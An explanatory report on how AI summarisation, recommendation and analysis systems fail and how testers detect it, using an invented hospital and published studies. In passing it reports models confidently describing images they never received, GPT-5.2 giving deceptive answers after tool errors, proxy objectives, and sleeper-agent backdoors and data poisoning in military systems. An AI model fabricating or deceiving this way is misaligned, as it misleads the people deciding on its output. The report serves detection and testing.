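# Failure modes of AI summarisation, recommendation and analysis systems and how to detect them

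## What these systems do and how their errors are classified

An AI decision-support system is software that turns documents or data into a summary, analysis or recommendation for a person making a decision. Most current systems rely on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and computer code to generate both. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence and compare courses of action, health economists use them to extract figures from clinical studies, and analysts use them to query official statistics. The person making the decision has usually not read the underlying material, because the system is meant to save them that work. An error in the output can therefore go unnoticed and affect the decision.

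Summarising shortens the material, and recommending puts options in order. Analysing produces something that no single document contains, such as a rate or a comparison. Real products combine these functions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorted the tasks of mostly American military systems into situational awareness, planning and prediction, and found that vendors' products often crossed the categories.

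Whatever their function, these systems work in much the same stages. At the input stage, the system receives or retrieves its source, the documents or data on which its output should rest. At the reading stage, it extracts facts and figures from the source and computes with them. At the writing stage, it produces text made up of claims, statements that can each be checked separately. At the ranking stage, it orders wards, targets or findings by importance. A person then decides, but that decision is less independent of the system than it looks. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that military systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". For example, an officer who is shown three options on a screen may not consider a fourth.

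### The hospital case

The worked examples use an invented hospital with invented numbers. Staff on its eight wards file about 400 incident reports a quarter on falls, medication errors and near misses. An assistant built on a language model processes these reports together with a table of patient-days (one patient in a bed for one day) for each ward. Every quarter it produces a two-page brief that summarises what happened, compares the wards and ranks where to add nurses. The director of nursing reads the brief and decides where to add them.

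### Five kinds of error

Poor input means that the source was wrong, incomplete or out of date before the system processed it. In March, Ward 6 switched to a new electronic form, which saved its reports in a folder that the assistant does not search. The brief shows two incidents on Ward 6 instead of 31, so the ward appears to be the safest in the hospital. The assistant correctly summarised and counted everything it received.

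In a misreading, the source contains the information, but the output misstates it or draws a wrong conclusion from it. For example, Ward 3 recorded 12 falls over 2,400 patient-days, or 5 per 1,000, and Ward 5 recorded 18 falls over 4,500 patient-days, or 4 per 1,000. The assistant compares the number of falls instead of the rates and reports that Ward 5 has the worse problem.

Fabrication, which most of the literature calls hallucination, is content that no source supports. For example, an assistant might attribute a run of medication errors on Ward 2 to a shortage of night pharmacists when none of the reports mention pharmacists. The explanation may be true, but nobody could tell from the reports.

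An omission leaves out information that the source contained and the reader needed. Seven of the nine falls on Ward 4 happened while the call bells were out of order. The brief includes the nine falls but not the broken bells, so the director sends a nurse, although repairing the bells would have done more good.

Finally, a system may have a wrong objective, one that differs from what its designers intended. Usually this is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what its designers want. The hospital wants fewer injured patients, but the assistant's developers tuned its ranking to reduce the number of reports, so it puts Ward 1, with 90 trivial reports, ahead of Ward 7, with eight reports of serious injury. A language model's own preferences can also pull its answer away from what the user wants, which is called value leakage.

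Poor input occurs at the input stage, misreading at the reading stage, and fabrication and omission mostly at the writing stage. A wrong objective shows most clearly in the ranking, but it can also slant a summary. These five error types don't cover the human decision. A director who accepts a bad ranking without enough checking shows automation bias, which is a failure of review and needs separate tests.

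### Borderline errors

One error usually causes others. The missing reports from Ward 6 make the count wrong, which makes the rate wrong and puts the ward in the wrong place in the ranking. A reviewer could log any of these errors, but the rule is to record only the earliest one, so the hospital logs one case of poor input and treats the rest as consequences.

Researchers who study failures in AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a database) follow a similar convention. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. *HPFA* (2026), on failures of reasoning in language models, gives a version that a tester can run. The tester keeps everything before a suspect step, replaces the step, regenerates everything after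 it, and checks whether the final answer is correct. The root cause is the earliest step whose correction fixes the final answer. At the hospital, this means adding the missing reports and running the assistant again. If Ward 6 is still in the wrong place, there is a second error, which gets its own log entry.

A failure's visible symptom is often a poor guide to its cause. In *DataSpace* (2026), a standard test for agents that analyse data from mixed files, researchers traced 136 failures of the model Grok 4.5. In 13 of them, the agent submitted no answer. Five of these were simple failures to finish, but the other eight followed an earlier error, for instance in interpreting the task or extracting the data.

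The earliest-stage rule can leave out useful information. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug saved a web error page in place of the material for an industry digest. The language model turned the error text into a fluent analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as routine news. Wu classifies the incident as fabrication but attributes the fault to the system that supplied the text, since the model processed it as it normally processes any input. The earliest-stage rule would classify the error as poor input. But a better model would have stopped at the error page, and a log that records only the error's origin would not show that this model failed to do so. Adding a second column for the form in which the error reached the reader is a simple remedy.

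Dropped qualifiers are hard to classify, so a second rule counts them all as omissions. Suppose a nurse writes that a fall "may have been related to" a new sedative, and the assistant writes that the sedative caused the fall. This error could be classified as a misreading, since the output differs from the source, or as a fabrication, since no source supports the causal claim. The rule counts it as an omission because the rest of the statement is kept and putting the missing words back corrects it.

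Other papers group omissions with fabrications. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), on methods for detecting hallucination, lists ten types for summaries of financial texts, including "omission of qualifiers" alongside swapped names, wrong numbers and invented details. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, classifies any clinically consequential omission as a hallucination, noting that leaving out a contraindication may be as harmful as fabrication. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* combines neglect, distortion and fabrication of the provided context in one of its seven categories. According to the survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap among such schemes indicates that researchers are still working out the categories. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure quite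 different things.

Keeping the kinds of error separate is more useful for a tester because they require different searches. A tester finds fabrications by checking whether the source supports what is in the output, and omissions by checking the source for content missing from the output. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of discharge summaries from a neonatal intensive care unit, separates errors into omission, unsupported assertion and contradiction, which correspond closely to omission, fabrication and misreading.

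### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if it agrees with the world. Suppose a nurse files a fall under Ward 7 out of habit, although the patient had moved to Ward 8 that morning. The assistant then writes that a patient fell on Ward 7. The claim is faithful because it matches the report, but it is false. Any test that compares the output with the source will pass it. The error comes from poor input, and only a check on the reports themselves will find it.

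The opposite case, a true claim without support, appears in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues. They had people examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article reported Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model added "2016", which was correct. Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. These correspond roughly to misreading and fabrication. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

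Those models were far weaker than present ones, so the percentages are of historical interest only. Whether an unsupported detail that happens to be true should count as an error is still an open question. Maynez and colleagues accept such a detail if it improves the summary, which seems reasonable for news. In decision support, it makes more sense to count it as a fabrication, because a reader who has only the brief and the reports cannot tell which unsupported details are true.

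### Silent errors

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent errors" for wrong outputs that look plausible and come with no sign that anything failed, which makes them harder to notice than crashes. It assigns each silent error in data analysis to one of five primary categories: selecting the wrong data, transforming data wrongly, miscalculating, getting the final output wrong, or relying on data that the system made up or could not support. Most of these categories are subdivisions of misreading, which is where a system that works with tables has most of its opportunities to go wrong.

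Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured how common silent errors are in one setting. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the databases of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, with 90 runs under each set of conditions. When the model had only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 71 programs ran and 46 of those gave a wrong answer. Adding a card that explained the dataset's codes and units reduced this to 23 of 69. Also allowing up to three attempts reduced it to 18 of 87 at best, or about one in five.

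The model got 69 of 90 answers exactly right whether it saw the error message from a failed attempt or simply tried again. One likely reason is that a program can pick the wrong unit without producing an error message. Necula classified each silent error by the first component that failed, which is similar to the earliest-stage rule. Of the 18 silent errors, seven had the wrong unit, six had the wrong form (such as a badly structured ranking), three used the wrong selection of data and two had wrong values.

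A system can also reach a correct answer by a faulty method. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) gave the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 100 database questions under three forms of instruction. Depending on the form, it answered only 20 to 24 correctly, and 11 to 13 of those correct answers came from queries that failed the researchers' validity checks. The checks compare each query with a reference query, so a few of the failed queries may be valid alternatives. If the hospital's assistant compares raw counts of falls when it should compare rates, it will still name the right ward in any quarter when the ward with the most falls also has the highest rate. A reviewer who checks only the answer will miss the error, and the same method could name the wrong ward the next quarter.

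Evidence is mixed on whether careful reading catches silent errors. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in the personal-assistant system, and people found about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something wrong in the output. The system's 4,286 automated tests did not flag most of the incidents. But in *When AI Gets HEOR Wrong*, a November 2026 conference abstract on health economics and outcomes research (HEOR), Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues conclude that people catch the most dangerous errors by means other than reading, because those errors look right.

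The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wu both designed and used the system and knew what its output should look like, yet the failures still lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The 70% is also a share only of the errors that somebody found. Srivastava and colleagues draw on their consultancy's in-house studies and give no counts.

### Measuring a detector

A detector is anything that flags suspect claims, whether a program, a second language model or a person. Suppose the hospital takes 200 claims from old briefs, and a nurse checks every one against the reports by hand and finds 20 wrong. The detector then goes over the same 200, with these (invented) results:

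| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are real errors, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags, 10 of 180, or 5.6%. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. Here 40% of the flags are false alarms even though the false-positive rate is only 5.6%, because correct claims outnumber wrong ones nine to one. This imbalance also makes accuracy of little use. The detector is right about 185 of the 200 claims, or 92.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 90%.

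Most automatic detectors score each claim and flag those that score above a threshold the user picks. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually produces more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random error above a random correct claim.

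If a detector gives two wrong claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct claims scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a wrong and a correct claim. The wrong claim has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision at the threshold a hospital uses, so AUROC should be reported with the other measures.

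### Other classifications

The five kinds sort errors by where they arise. Other schemes use different criteria and include things the five leave out.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in the IAPS memo, divide the failures of military systems into technical and institutional ones. They split technical failures into two groups. The first, misalignment, closely matches the "wrong objective" category, as when a system learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easier to confirm. The second, adversarial compromise, has no real counterpart among the five. An enemy may poison a model's training data, feed it false sensor readings during operations, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally in tests but changes its behaviour when a certain trigger appears (a "sleeper agent").

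False sensor readings count as poor input, but an adversary who causes them will adapt to the hospital's checks, unlike an accidental fault. A sleeper agent is worse, because tests on ordinary cases will not reveal it. The institutional failures in the memo concern the people around the system and include automation bias and deskilling, which is the gradual loss of the ability to do the assessment without the machine. The memo has no separate entry for fabrication or omission, which is strange given how much of an intelligence analyst's work consists of summaries.

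The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University offers questions for commanders to ask before they rely on a system. They cover whether the system's scope is well defined, whether the training data supports its conclusions, and human-machine interaction, which again includes automation bias. Scope includes context shift, the use of a system in settings unlike those of its training. Probasco and colleagues, who set out the same framework, give the example of a program trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. A log built on the five kinds would record many misreadings but would not show the owner that the system was being used in the wrong country.

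Scope also covers questions that have no certain answer, such as what an enemy will do next. If the hospital's assistant forecast exactly 14 falls on Ward 3 next quarter, its data, arithmetic and wording could all be sound, but the forecast would be too certain. Probasco and colleagues would rather a system report how often unrest followed certain indicators in the past than give a flat "90% chance of an uprising". The data questions overlap with poor input but also cover the model's training data. This data may be scarce, since there have been a few hundred uprisings at most, or skewed, since enemies practise deception.

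The list by Srivastava and colleagues, for a meeting of the professional society ISPOR, is the nearest in purpose to the five kinds. It has five silent failures:

- fabrication, such as references that do not exist
- confident mis-extraction, meaning wrong figures from source documents
- logic errors that appear only on recalculation, such as a probability above one for a subgroup of patients
- drift, where an update to the underlying model changes the outputs and breaks earlier validation
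- automation complacency, where a fluent output discourages scrutiny

Mis-extraction and the logic errors are both misreadings. Drift is better understood as a reason to repeat the tests for all five kinds of error than as a sixth kind, because a hospital that tested its assistant in January knows rather little about the version it is running in June. The list does not include poor input, omission or wrong objectives.

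Srivastava and colleagues describe pairing each failure with a check that reliably catches it. For the most dangerous failures, they name independent recomputation, source tracing and checks specified in advance. Recomputation would expose the false comparison of Wards 3 and 5, and source tracing would expose the error about the night pharmacists on Ward 2. Neither would find the broken call bells on Ward 4, because both start from the claims in the brief, which doesn't mention the bells.

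## Checking what went into the system

To find problems in a system's input, such as the reports missing from Ward 6, a tester must compare the input with something outside the system, like a register of reports or the original of a scanned page. Comparing the system's output with its input won't reveal these problems. The hospital's numbers are again invented.

### Files that never arrived

An AI system may not receive the full text of a file. An upload can fail, a link can lead to a login page, or a long document can lose its last pages at the system's length limit. A scanned PDF may contain only images of pages, with no text for the software to extract. A person would report the missing text, but a language model may write an answer anyway, because it produces likely text from whatever it has, and the question and file name often suggest what such a document would contain.

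OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, to test whether its models would still answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of its GPT-5 launch post, the older model o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The next versions did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports rates of 34.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 54% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. When the prompt also required a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", the rates were 34.3% and 88.8%. OpenAI attributes the rise partly to GPT-5.2 following the format when it should have declined to answer. But GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 without the strict format, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The jump from 9% to 34% is harder to interpret because the launch post and the card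 may not have used the same prompts.

All of these models are about a year old or more, and later evidence is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context on health questions when information might be missing. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result measures the removed-image rate. Because that rate has both risen and fallen between versions, a hospital should test the version it uses and repeat the test after each update.

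Other companies' models have the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images, and counted the answers that described visual details without any sign of doubt. The leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in model evaluations, most did it 90–100% of the time. *Mirage* also asked Gemini 3 Pro, 200 times for each type of image, to diagnose chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and skin photographs that did not exist. The answers were heavily skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a photograph that failed to upload could produce a cancer diagnosis.

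Correct answers are weak evidence that a system read its input, because a model can correctly answer questions about images it never received. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public part of a chest X-ray question set. Using only patterns in the text, it beat the leading image-reading models on the held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

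The basic check compares a list of the files sent with a list of the files read. Recording the page count and the number of characters extracted from each file will also expose files that arrived empty or cut short. Hetzscholdt recommends such records in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to the model Claude. Ordinary software should produce them, because a language model can invent a list of files as easily as a summary. The hospital should build the list of files sent from the reporting forms, which record 31 submissions from Ward 6. If it uses the folder that the assistant searches, both lists will omit Ward 6's missing reports and the check will not detect the gap.

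A second check is to ask the system questions it could answer only by reading the file. Testers can add a random four-digit code to the end of each test file and ask for it. A guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and placing the code at the end also tests whether the whole file arrived. "Was the patient who fell elderly?" is a poor question because most such patients are. The prompt should allow "not in the file" as an answer, because of how strict formats affected GPT-5.2. A correct code proves only that the text was available to the system, not that the system used it in the summary.

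To check whether a system used an input, the tester can remove it and see what changes. Asadi and colleagues point out that if a model's answers stay much the same without the image, the model is not basing them on the image. The hospital can run the assistant once with Ward 3's reports and once without. The second brief should state that there are no reports for Ward 3. If it contains a similar paragraph about falls and busy nights, the paragraph in the first brief was probably based very little on the reports.

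### Text damaged by scanning or speech recognition

Some of the hospital's reports are on paper, and optical character recognition (OCR) software has to turn the scans into text. Traditional OCR recognises the characters on the page, and its typical mistake is to confuse similar shapes, such as "e" and "c". Many newer systems are vision-language models, which generate the text from the image and from what they have learned about language. This helps with faint or smudged print, because the surrounding words narrow down what a word could be. It also means that their mistakes tend to be real words that fit the sentence, so a spelling checker that would flag "patlent" would miss a wrong surname.

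Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared 17 systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The usual measure is the character error rate (CER), the number of characters an editor would have to insert, delete or change to correct the text, divided by the number of characters in the correct version. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.72% per page, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional system.

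But the vision-language models also made errors that barely affect these rates. They replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, usually where the page was legible. They also added names to lists of people, which is alarming in an archive that investigators use to identify victims of state violence. Where the page was unreadable, most models wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model. The prompt had told the models that accept instructions to mark such passages as illegible. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not count them, so their frequency is unknown.

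A low error rate can hide such errors because it weights every character equally. Suppose a 1,500-character incident report states that a patient received hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and the scan changes this to hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine. The names differ by three letters, so the error rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. A system that instead gets one letter wrong in each of 30 ordinary words has an error rate of 2%, but readers can still understand the report and identify the right drug.

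Qwen 3.6 made almost no errors on most pages but failed badly on a few, leaving out large parts or repeating the same fragment many times. Its median error rate was 1.72% and its mean was 11.17%, above the 10.23% of the best traditional system. A small random sample could easily miss all of the bad pages, but software can find many of them by flagging pages with unusually little text or long repetitions.

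The main check is to compare a sample of the text with the original pages. The reviewer should score names, drugs, doses, dates and ward numbers separately from the rest, which is close to what Gardella and colleagues propose for archives. It may also help to run a traditional system alongside a vision-language model and look at where they disagree. Gardella and colleagues found hints that the two fail in different places but say this needs more testing.

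Dictated reports need the same check against the recording. The word error rate, the standard measure for speech recognition, has the same weakness as the character error rate, which is that it doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. If the software drops "no" from "the patient reported no dizziness before the fall", it has made one error in eight words and reversed the finding. In either case, the hospital should log the error as poor input when separate software produced the text, because the assistant correctly read the text it received.

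### Superseded and conflicting documents

A document can be complete and accurately transcribed but no longer apply. Suppose the hospital replaced its night staffing policy on 1 April, but the old one is still in the assistant's folder. The assistant accurately cites the old policy's minimum of two nurses for Ward 7, but its recommendation is wrong because the new policy requires three.

A reviewer can check each cited document against a register that lists when it took effect, when it lapsed and what replaced it. The document should have been in force during the period the brief covers. A brief on January to March should apply the policy in force in those months, even if the assistant writes it in April, after a new policy has replaced it.

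A register does not settle conflicts between current documents. If the finance department counts 2,400 patient-days on Ward 3 and the bed-management system counts 2,520, the hospital needs a rule for which figure to use, and the brief should mention the disagreement. Otherwise the assistant may use one figure in the summary and the other in the ranking.

Registers also have gaps, because somebody has to enter each replacement. An LLM judge, a language model that checks another system's output, may not make up for these gaps when given the register and the documents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested this arrangement and found that judges performed worse with an incomplete record than with no record.

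They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set out many of the internet's technical standards, because the publisher keeps an exact record of which one replaced which. They chose 48 replacements and, for each, wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document. They also wrote correct answers to catch judges that object to anything old. Some of these cited the old document for a date before its replacement existed. Others cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, but not the sentences that stated the replacement, so it had to infer it. They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason.

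With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the links from the record. For the 24 faults whose link was gone, the record now listed the old document as still in force, and a lookup would catch none of them. These are the numbers that each judge caught:

| Judge | Texts only, no record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
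|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judge did not comment on most of the missed answers. The drop appeared again when the researchers deleted a second random set of links, though half of those links were also in the first set.

The immediate reason is that a gap in a record looks the same as evidence that a document is current. The judges gave this apparent evidence more weight than the two texts in front of them. Why they did so is not established, but Shah and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The judges may have trusted the record because nothing suggested it was incomplete. A short, explicit line just before the task may have outweighed evidence they had to infer from two abstracts. Or they may have treated the line as part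 of the question rather than as evidence.

The first explanation fits the table best. A warning left the line just as short and prominent, yet with it Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of their lost catches. The judges also did badly when the record contained a true statement that it listed no replacement, so the drop did not depend on an explicit false statement. With the warning, the judges' false alarms on documents still in force also returned to roughly the level seen without a record, which suggests that the warning led them to set the record aside and judge by the texts, instead of deciding for each document which source to trust.

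The reply format may have hidden some of what Gemini detected. When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the reasons a judge could give, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults. None of the other judges chose it more than three times. Such an option is easy to add, but a hospital can't rely on it.

A safer design runs the two checks separately. Software looks up every document in the register, a judge reads the texts without seeing the register, and a person looks at anything that either one flags. Based on Shah and colleagues' counts, this would have caught 47 of the 48 faults with GPT-5.5 or Gemini as the judge, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. Giving the judge the incomplete record with a warning caught 47 with GPT-5.5, 46 with Gemini, 41 with Claude and 29 with Gemma, so separate checks would have done at least as well with every judge and much better with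 the weakest. However, they would also have wrongly flagged six to nine of the 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

Two other results matter when choosing a judge. In a pilot, the smaller model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults from the texts, but it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that were correct for their date, so it was rejecting almost anything old. All four judges in the main test did worse when the replacement had a different title from the original. Gemma caught 29 of 33 faults when the titles were nearly identical and 2 of 15 when they were not. A hospital that replaces its "Night staffing policy" with a "Safe care framework" should expect the weaker result.

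### Wrong values from tools

Many systems fetch data as they work by calling tools, such as a database query or a calculator. If a call fails with an error message, the model can respond to the failure. In OpenAI's December 2025 tests in which every call to the browsing tool returned an error, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a deceptive answer 9.1% of the time, far less often than when images were missing. If a tool instead returns a plausible but wrong value, the model gets no error message. This is a silent error, like those in data analysis, except that the error is in the data the model received.

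Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, measured the difference the signal makes. They recorded nine automated online commerce workflows running correctly and picked 167 points at which a value affected the result. Each model under test took over at one of these points, given the same history. In one version the latest value was correct, in another it was wrong but plausible, and in a third the tool had visibly failed. In one example of a plausible wrong value, the profile of a customer who mostly watches local football comes back as "blockchain" because one video mentioned digital tokens for fans.

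Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72–83% of the tasks when the value was correct, 51–56% after a visible failure and 28–40% after a silent error. They noticed and tried to deal with only 21–34% of the silent errors. In 146 of the 167 cases, the wrong value would have changed the final result.

Noticing an error was often not enough. When a model noticed one, it succeeded 66% of the time if it called the tool again and 39% if it did not. Some models fetched the correct value but later lost it, for instance by replacing it with an assumption. Zhang and colleagues also told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but they completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve at all.

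Real systems could easily do worse than this. In the test, calling the same tool again returned the right value, but a broken database will usually return the same wrong value every time. This is a good reason to put the checks in ordinary software outside the model.

A type check confirms that a value is the right kind, for example that a patient-day count is a whole number and a ward code is one of the hospital's eight. A range check confirms that the value is possible. Ward 3 has 30 beds, so in a 90-day quarter it can have at most 2,700 patient-days. If the tool returns Ward 5's figure of 4,500 by mistake, the range check rejects it. But if it returns Ward 3's figure from the previous quarter, 2,250, the value passes, and the ward's rate comes out as 5.3 falls per 1,000 patient-days instead of 5.

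Range and type checks catch impossible values but let plausible ones through. The wrong values in the RITE test all had the right format by design. Models did worst when the wrong value was a category, such as a label that was too broad or too narrow, and completed only 14% of those tasks. Range checks don't work on categories. If the tool labels an injury as a near miss, the report passes because that label is on the approved list.

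Catching plausible errors requires comparing the data with a second source. The hospital can add up the patient-days for all eight wards and compare the sum with the total in its billing system, which would expose the outdated figure for Ward 3. This works only if the billing system doesn't draw on the same table. A simpler way to catch outdated values is to require a date with every value and reject those from the wrong period. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their test because a model cannot detect them without dated evidence.

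### Data that no longer resemble the original data

Sometimes each report is correct, but the reports as a whole have changed since the developers built and tested the system. This is called data drift, and it differs from an update to the underlying model because only the input changes. The flood-detection program from Houston might fail in Germany for a similar reason, but data drift happens gradually and in one place.

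A common measure is the population stability index, which compares each category's share of the data at two times. It is the sum over all categories of (p − q) · ln(p/q), where p is the old share, q is the new share and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that when the developers tested the assistant, 50% of the hospital's reports concerned falls, 30% medication errors and 20% near misses, and that the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%.

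| Category | p | q | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 0.054 |
| Medication errors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near misses | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.560 | 0.084 |
| Total | | | | | 0.137 |

The index is about 0.14. It would be zero if nothing had changed, and no category can lower it, because p − q and ln(p/q) have the same sign. Falls and near misses both moved by 15 percentage points, but near misses contribute more because they started from a smaller share. If a category disappears, q is zero and the formula is undefined, so testers usually merge rare categories before calculating the index.

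Whether 0.14 is a lot depends partly on the number of reports. With three categories, chance alone produces an index of around 0.01 if each period has 400 reports, and around 0.2 if each has 20. The hospital can get a better sense of what is normal by calculating the index for past quarters, when it knows the assistant worked.

The index can't show why the shares changed. More near misses could mean that the wards have become more dangerous, or that nurses now report incidents they used to ignore because of a training course. The index also can't show whether the assistant's output has got worse. An assistant that handles near misses well may work just as well on the new mix, but only a test on recent reports can confirm this.

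The index also does not detect changes that leave the shares the same. It is zero if the number of reports doubles in every category, or if nurses start using new abbreviations that the assistant misreads. The result depends on the choice of categories too. If the 29 reports missing from Ward 6 had the same mix of incident types as the rest, an index calculated by incident type would stay at zero. Calculated by ward, it would reach about 0.20, assuming that Ward 6 used to file 31 of the hospital's 400 reports and the other wards did not change. The hospital should therefore calculate the index for several sets of categories and track the raw counts as well.

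### Deliberate tampering

Someone may also corrupt the input on purpose, by altering records or adding text meant to steer the system. Checks designed to catch accidental errors give limited protection against an attacker who adapts, and OpenAI cautions that its tests for resistance to attack cover only attacks it knows about. The hospital should restrict who can add or change source files and log every change.

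## Checking that data and documents were read correctly

A system can receive complete and current input and still misread it. With data, it may use the wrong table or column, confuse units, divide by the wrong number, run faulty code, or choose a method that does not answer the question. With text, it may attribute a statement to the wrong person, change a date, drop a "not", or present a coincidence as a cause. A tester can find all of these errors by checking the output against the source, which contains the right information. The difficulty is knowing where to look when the output seems normal, and distinguishing misreadings from differences in judgement that careful analysts could defend.

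### One comparison and several ways to get it wrong

Suppose the hospital also gives its assistant a table of infections. Last quarter Ward 1 had 12 infections in 4,000 patient-days and Ward 8 had 9 in 1,500 (these numbers, like all the hospital's, are invented). As with the falls on Wards 3 and 5, the assistant compares counts instead of rates and reports that Ward 1 has the worse problem. The rates are 3 infections per 1,000 patient-days on Ward 1 and 6 on Ward 8, so a director who relied on the report to place one nurse would choose the wrong ward.

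The same two rows offer other opportunities for error:

| Misreading | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | Divides by available bed-days (4,500 and 3,600) instead of occupied ones | 2.7 on Ward 1, 2.5 on Ward 8 |
| Wrong unit | Divides Ward 8's infections for the quarter by its patient-days for one month (500) | 18 on Ward 8 |
| Faulty code | Counts positive laboratory tests, of which Ward 1's 12 infections produced 30 and Ward 8's produced 9 | 7.5 on Ward 1, 6 on Ward 8 |
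| Wrong method | Averages the two rates to get a rate for both wards together | 4.5, when the correct figure is 21/5,500, or 3.8 |

The first and third of these put Ward 1 on top again, this time with a rate that looks properly calculated.

Even the correct rates are uncertain, because the counts are small. If every patient-day carried the same risk on both wards, each infection would have a 1,500/5,500, or 27%, chance of occurring on Ward 8, and the chance of nine or more of the 21 occurring there would be about 9%. The doubled rate is therefore a reason to look at Ward 8, but not strong proof that the ward is more dangerous. The evidence is weaker still if infections spread from patient to patient, because they then come in clusters.

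### How often data analyses fail silently

Yan and colleagues, whose categories of silent error appeared earlier, audited DS-STAR, an agent that plans an analysis, runs the code and repeatedly checks its own plan. They gave it 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (70%) ended in a silent error, where the result looked normal but was wrong. Despite the agent's checks, these silent errors occurred in 38% of all tasks.

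In one task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It didn't specify how to match the rows, so the database paired each row in one ranking with every row in the other and returned 25 rows. In another task, an agent joined two tables and the join dropped a year. Neither operation produced an error message, because both were valid instructions.

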